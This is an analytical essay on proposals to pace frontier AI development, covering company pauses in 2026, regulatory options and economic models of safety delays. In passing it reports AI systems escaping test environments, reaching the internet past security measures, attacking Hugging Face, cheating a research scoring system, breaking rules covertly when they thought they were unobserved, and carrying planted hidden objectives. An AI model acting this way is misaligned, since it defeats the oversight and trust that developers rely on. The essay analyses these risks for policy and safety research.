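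More efficient methods would further weaken a cap on chips, because developers can get more out of the chips they already have. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee says efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Even a government that knew where every chip was would not know what the chips were being used for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A satellite can find a large data centre, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Tracking chips can therefore support a crude limit on the size of data centres,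 but a limit on how companies use them would also require inspectors inside the buildings.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were asking for the means to slow development, which is a smaller request than asking anyone to slow down.

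Their employers then stopped some of their own work, mostly after agents had broken out of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt in August to one kind of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause in its riskier training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in September, after an internal model got round security measures and reached the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay to the training of Anthropic's next model.

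| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Sales of existing models | Two weeks; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests; higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training; sales | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No date set; OpenAI said it would resume once it trusted its new safeguards |
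| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller research projects; safety work; sales | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Sales of models already released | No date set |

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic delayed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they behave as intended. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed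 limit' on AI* reports. Anthropic is also pausing the release of advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The companies are the main source for every row of the table. In the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The blogger accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

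An outside check is becoming possible, though. Anthropic has let staff from METR, the testing nonprofit, review internal data and interview employees. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The finding was unflattering for a company promising caution. Investigators with the same access could confirm when a training run began.

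Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds also had to buy them then, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

These pauses show that competition does not make stopping impossible. They are much weaker evidence that companies would accept a long slowdown, because each company chose what to stop and kept its products on sale, and most of the pauses lasted weeks.

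### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

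He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a network it controlled.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same. Neither company committed to the second, which would require rivals to slow down together.

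Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the promise about evaluators has been kept only in part. Companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. The promise is still useful if evaluators can see enough to catch a broken commitment, but each company controls the details that determine whether they can.

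### The two statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's first reason would then no longer apply, and he would have to base his case on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay for that confidence. People who want to pace AI and people who want to halt it disagree mainly about whether such confidence is justified, and a six-week delay does not settle that question.

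Amodei wants Congress to turn five principles into law:

1. Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and officials could block an unacceptably dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
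4. Companies would wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
5. Officials could block the training or use of models that reached a given capability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic's CEO thinks the waiting period should start at 60 to 90 days and that an agency should be able to extend it. In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with exceptions for safety and security research.

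Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Amodei worries about badly built systems, but NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned one. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

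That is a striking promise from a company founded to build AGI, but it isn't yet a policy. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea". According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the statement doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a way to measure the limits on 22 November. He suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual form is a logarithm:

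*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(next token)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower *L* means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives OpenAI's figures. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures convert into a typical probability for the right token.

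| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not known in advance |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied very large changes in ability. That is a reason to set a limit early, but also to doubt that anyone can say which limit is safe. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to pass a set prediction score until they can monitor AI much better. One milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't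 define the milestone or say who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no first limit or date.

The measure also has gaps, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists several that Pachocki admits. The test data come from OpenAI's private code, so rivals can't reproduce the scores, and other companies use different data. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and keep improving its agents. A regulator would need a common test and other measures of capability. Still, publishing the figures helped competitors see where OpenAI stands, which makes the proposal more credible than a call for restraint alone.

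### Four ways to write a slowdown into law

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed proposals, though its forecasters call them tentative and spent less than a week on them. They give four options, ordered roughly from the simplest to the most ambitious.

During a temporary halt in which all compute goes to serving customers, companies could still prepare data for later or find cheaper ways to run existing models.

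The second is a permanent division of compute. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its products would be paying for research its competitors could also use. The forecasters would start with a 5% safety share and raise it if the arrangement worked.

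The third option would let companies use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period works the same way but is much shorter. A model that finished training on 1 January 2027 could start improving its successor on 15 January under Anthropic's current trial, some time between 2 March and 1 April under Amodei's proposed law, and on 1 October under the nine-month rule. Inspectors would have to judge which uses count as AI research, and companies would have an incentive to describe such work as something else.

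The fourth sets a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. This rewards safer methods as well as slower ones, so a company with good safeguards could move faster. But the 1% comes from an example in which the total chance of an AI takeover is still about 40%. The forecasters point out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. The 1% limit shows how dangerous they think the race is, and few people would call it an acceptable standard.

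Of these, the waiting period looks easiest to start with. Its length is a plain number, and people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have little reason to object, because if they are right, it would burden companies very little. A risk ceiling would limit the right thing, but it relies on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well.

All four need someone to do the checking. Hassabis has long favoured an international body for this, and in 2025 he called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects, alongside his CERN-like research effort. Such a body could apply the same measurements to every company, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can do for its rivals. It would still need governments to give it access and act on its findings.

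### Washington, Beijing and competition law

US President Donald Trump is the most immediate obstacle to any of this becoming law. The New Indian Express reports that within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has softened its position a little since. It brokered the voluntary White House accord, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

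A new Congress will meet in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls there for restrictions. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Federal limits before 2029 therefore probably require Trump to change his mind, and an accident could persuade him more easily than a written argument.

China has its own reason for suspicion, because Amodei asks the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety while keeping advanced chips away from China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The charge is partly fair, since Amodei wants to preserve the American lead. He could reply that the United States needs that lead to slow down without falling behind, because US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project adds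 that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That should help for a while, but it becomes less reliable as Chinese researchers make more discoveries of their own.

Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products could look like such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to The New Indian Express, he wants a waiver that would let companies agree on limits. His proposed legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't have to make a deal with one another. OpenAI's shared thresholds would need either a waiver or a law.

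### Who would gain from the rules

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that suit them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call *regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

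Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a related complaint in June 2025, when he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang said companies make technology safe by developing it openly. He also has a financial interest in the dispute, because Nvidia sells most AI chips and a slowdown might reduce its sales.

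The best evidence for capture is a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Critics evidently had some effect. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's leading lobbyists promised to revise the bill, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

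The suspicion fits some proposals much better than others. Rich companies can more easily afford expensive audits, and a weak federal law that overrides strong state laws would help every large developer. But a waiting period would hurt the company with the best model most, since a follower loses less by leaving its model idle. A capability ceiling would let rivals catch up while the leader waited. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, according to UA.News. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

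Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. Mandatory reports would be much stronger if officials could use them to block a model, a power Amodei does propose for his tests and audits.

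### What the public says

Polls in the United States have consistently found more support for caution than for speed. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed about 3,000 adults and asked them to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

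In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits, and its choice of question may have affected the result, but the result resembles Gallup's.

Support for a pause depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". About 69% did. When the research group Rethink Priorities worded the question differently that spring, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. People may like the idea of slower AI without having decided what they would give up for it, and they might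 answer differently if asked to weigh a slowdown against a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead.

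## How much safety a delay buys

Delaying AI could mean a later cancer drug or a smaller national lead, but it can also make AI safer in two ways. It gives people time to find out how dangerous the technology is, so they can avoid using it if the danger is too great. It also gives researchers time to make the technology less dangerous, which helps even if nobody has assessed the danger. Economists have modelled both benefits, but their results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

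### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the more capable it has become, the more damage it will do.

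Society learns simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the chance of a disaster starts at μ, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate λ, then after *t* years without one the chance has fallen to

μe^(−λ*t*) / (μe^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ)

In the main example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming (μ) is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the yearly rate of arrival (λ) is 0.05. The chance that a disaster is coming falls to 13% after ten years without one, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

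In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage. They assume that half the sectors using it could not switch back, and that a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years, and only about 3% of sectors should be using it by year 20.

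If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the technology would also do more damage in a disaster. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

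The second reason depends on the assumption that people value each future year 4% less than the one before. Benefits that grow by 3.8% a year then lose only about 0.2% of their value with each year. The whole stream is worth about 500 times its first year, so a year's delay loses only about 0.2% of the total. People who die during that year lose far more, so Bostrom's calculations, which count only people now alive, favour much shorter waits.

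Acemoglu and Lensman's model is also about how a technology spreads into use, so it does not directly support halting research. It fits a rule that allows AI in translation now and keeps it out of power-grid control until later. They find that such a rule can improve on leaving the choice to companies, which adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast no matter how little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society discovers harms only by using the technology.

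His model has two periods. In the first, a government decides how much AI use to allow, from none to all. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period equals the share of use allowed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and the government counts the second period at 90% of the first (δ = 0.9). If it could learn nothing, it should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If it can learn from use and then withdraw AI, the limit rises to

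(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 39%

(The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but Gans's starting payoffs give a plus.) At a 35% chance of harm, the government expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. It expects to gain 0.585 in the second, because it will keep AI only if AI has proved harmless.

The answer changes if nobody can withdraw AI once people use it. With the same payoffs and a 20% chance of harm, the government should start with about 69% of full use instead of 100%, so that it can still avoid some of the damage if evidence of harm appears. With a 26% chance of harm, it should start with about 47% of full use instead of none, because it needs some use to learn whether AI is harmful. Gans's general results are as follows.

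| How society learns | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines, which behave much the same after release. They work less well when AI changes how people behave. For example, a chatbot may put students off studying at first but later give them a better way to learn, and a short trial would show only the first effect.

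Gans is concerned mainly with harms that society can survive, such as lost jobs and misinformation, so his argument doesn't cover catastrophes. He also recommends funding several designs of AI at once, so that a regulator who finds the main one harmful has an alternative. Specialised tools could be that alternative, but only for the tasks they can do.

### Adaptive speed limits

To learn what the agents that attacked Hugging Face would do, OpenAI had to build them, but it didn't have to sell them. Learning "by doing" can therefore come from development as well as use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both, along with learning by waiting, in a single model. In the model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator, and may care less about them than everyone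 else.

They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which is a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets each new cap using what it has learned from the company's progress or the passage of time. It might double the permitted size of a model after a reassuring test, or leave the cap unchanged after a worrying one. The company may go more slowly, and it pays no tax as long as it stays below the cap. The regulator chooses the cap's path by working out how fast it would scale up if it ran the company itself.

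Irreversibility makes this work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a larger model would bring society a benefit of 1 a year for two years if it is safe, and a loss of 5 a year if it is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and after a year everyone will know whether it is.

| | Society's expected gain | Company's expected gain, if it bears a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up now, with no way back | 0.8 | 1.6 |
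| Wait a year, then scale up only if it is safe | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scale up now, and scale back if it is dangerous | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Society does better to wait, even though the larger model has a positive expected value in its first year, because the company can't scale back afterwards. If it could, society would want it to go ahead at once. The company would rather not wait, so the cap is needed to make it do so.

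The regulator doesn't also need to push a slow company forward. In this example, society prefers to wait whenever the chance of danger is above 9%, and the company only when it is above 33%. Any evidence bad enough to make the company wait would therefore make society want to wait too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalises this reasoning. It shows that society does at least as well under the speed limit as it would if the regulator ran the company, whatever the company knows and however much its interests favour taking risks. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

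A regulator might announce a schedule of taxes on scaling up and later prefer to change it. A company that foresaw this could adjust its behaviour to influence the change. In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if technology advances in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that provides the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it.

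This is a good argument for letting an agency extend Amodei's proposed waiting period, but it doesn't show whether the period should be 60 days or two years. The model also leaves out rivalry, because it has only one company, which always obeys the cap.

A period without serious harm can also mislead a regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature with hindsight, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. The preceding years were poor evidence about agents that didn't yet exist, though the attack doesn't show that Koh and Sanguanmoo were wrong about 2023, when the models were far weaker.

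Their model can also let a harmful technology become safe over time at some rate, for example because researchers find a fix. They assume that making it safe never gets easier as the technology grows. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the regulator also has to know how quickly fixes will arrive.

### Halving the danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives numbers for that rate. His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In the scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

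Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that total leaves a 50% risk, and halving it again leaves 29%.

He then supposes that a government promises to keep the combined hazard of three leading companies below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each company. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. The whole period can therefore last at most 30 months. Four steps then give the minimum time that safety research needs.

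1. Without any safety research, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit.
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
4. The halvings therefore take about 17 of the 30 months.

Gan assumes that extra compute speeds up safety research much less than proportionally. Companies normally give it 5% of their compute, and a halving then takes about eight months. Giving it all their compute, 20 times as much, would make it only about 2.7 times as fast. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, the halvings would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity, and at 57% no compute is left for building the final model.

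He calls his main policy *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, companies stop improving their models and put all their compute into safety research. Their compute doubles every six months, so they end the year with four times as much. They can then repeat the original 18 months of development using an eighth of their compute at each stage, instead of half. They put the rest into safety research too, so customers get nothing until month 30.

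| Policy | Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with all spare compute on safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay with 39% of compute for customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

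If productivity is 69% of the assumed level, the 12-month policy only just keeps the hazard below the limit. The 13% loss of services over five years looks modest because services grow so quickly that the fourth and fifth years make up most of the total, but customers lose all the services they would have had in the first two years.

The plan's least realistic assumption is that a company with no customers for 30 months could keep paying for compute that doubles every six months. The replay depends on that growth, and Gan acknowledges that his model takes it as given, regardless of policy.

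Some of the benefit may be available without any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers companies that move compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and keep developing at full speed. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services at the period's average level. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. If his assumptions are right, a government that can't get agreement on a slowdown could still reduce the risk by requiring more safety research, though a 51% risk would still be enormous.

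Whether companies should also take compute from capability research depends on whether the chips used for it can serve customers as soon as development ends. If they can, finishing early is valuable, so delay costs much more than if they can't. Gan also cites a frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on compute went to purposes other than paying customers. He finds that at that level, slowing research is the cheaper way to provide safety in either case.

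The inputs to all these results are judgements, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year that a rival would need to catch up come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters also guessed that a system of safety checks would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treated this system as a 12-month pause and calculated his central number, the monthly productivity of safety research, from the guessed reduction in risk.

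Other forecasters put the overall danger much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. His results appear in single-author working papers. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, though he says he checked all of it himself. The papers are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the 8% figure is not a forecast of what a delay would achieve.

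How much safety a delay buys depends most on how productive safety research is. If that research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development for a year by limiting research compute raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. Requiring companies to do their research with models from 21 months earlier raises the risk by 16.8 points.

A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even then, because companies restart with more compute and so spend less time at the later, more dangerous stages. Critics of a pause fear this overhang, but here it reduces the risk. Gan assumes, however, that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous, and without that assumption the benefit could disappear.

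### What a month of safety research achieves

Gan says nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. But researchers have measured progress on particular safety problems, and some of it is impressive.

In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, called "automated alignment researchers", worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential it closed. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in seven days, using the best existing methods. The Claude agents closed 97% after another five days and about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

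A short delay could help a great deal if most safety research went like this experiment. But Anthropic chose a problem that a computer can score, and few safety problems can be scored that way. The best method worked well on new mathematics problems and less well on programming. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on one of its own Claude models. Some of the agents also looked for ways to cheat the scoring, so people still had to check their work. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for methods once someone has defined success, but weak evidence that AI can work out what would make a superhuman system safe.

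In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, came closer to Gan's halvings by training OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against acting covertly. In their tests, the share of cases in which o3 secretly broke the rules fell from 13% to 0.4%, which is five halvings, nearly as many as Gan's scenario requires. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

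Even a real improvement in a model's behaviour may not carry over to later systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were newer models working together under reduced safeguards. The attack doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier training had failed, but it would have been hard to predict from a low rate of misbehaviour by one model working alone.

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which takes away some of the time it was meant to gain. Training on human ratings, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT useful. Gan finds that a government loses little by setting companies' safety budgets before it knows how productive safety research is, unless that research also speeds up capabilities.

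Researchers could better measure how productive safety research is by planting faults in models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. If outside testers repeated the exercise every few months with stronger models and better-hidden faults, they could see whether detection was improving faster than the models. This would be better than working backwards from a guess, though it would still not give a probability of catastrophe.

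### Early or late

People who agree on a year's delay may still disagree about when to have it. An early delay leaves more time to use what researchers learn to make later models safer, while a late delay lets them study systems closer to the dangerous ones, perhaps with much better AI assistants. Amodei's view of the 2023 proposals favours a late delay, and Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause before deployment rests on similar reasoning.

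Gan compares the two by asking what one more month of waiting is worth. The gain is

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the fraction by which a month of research cuts later hazards, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start of his scenario, *m* is 0.086 with the usual safety budget, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month of waiting removes about 0.117 of hazard. The gain shrinks as companies advance, because less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running. After month 15.9 of the 18, waiting does more harm than good.

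That calculation assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results never go out of date. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which companies move their capability compute into safety research.

| How productive safety research is by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best time to start the pause | Fall in risk from 75% if companies start at once | Fall if they start at the best time |
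|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early results also lose value. Even then, it reduces the final risk only from about 30% to 27%. Supporters of a late pause could reply that the assumed threefold gain in productivity is too low. The case for waiting would be stronger if AI assistants made safety research ten times as productive, or if nearly everything learned from today's models became useless. The automated researchers make this reply somewhat more plausible, since the models of 2023 could not have done their work.

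Waiting too long is much more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when AI does most of the work of improving itself. Under his basic assumptions, a pause that starts after month 16.7 adds to the danger even with the extra safety compute. A limit on monthly hazard narrows the choice further. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within a limit three times as loose as his usual one. Earlier pauses don't protect the final models well enough, and later ones start after the hazard has passed the limit.

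A government aiming for that window would have about ten weeks in which to start. It would need to know how far AI had advanced inside the companies and how much faster progress was about to become. Bostrom's warning about pausing too early still applies, but in Gan's examples, starting at once instead of at the best time loses at most about three percentage points, while waiting too long can eliminate the whole benefit.

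Safety research also takes less away from customers when it is done early. Gan finds that companies should divert compute from customers to safety research mostly at the start, when there is less compute and the models are weaker, so each chip provides less valuable service. A company can do this without deciding when to pause. It could increase its safety research now and halt development only when its tests show that the next model would be too dangerous to build.
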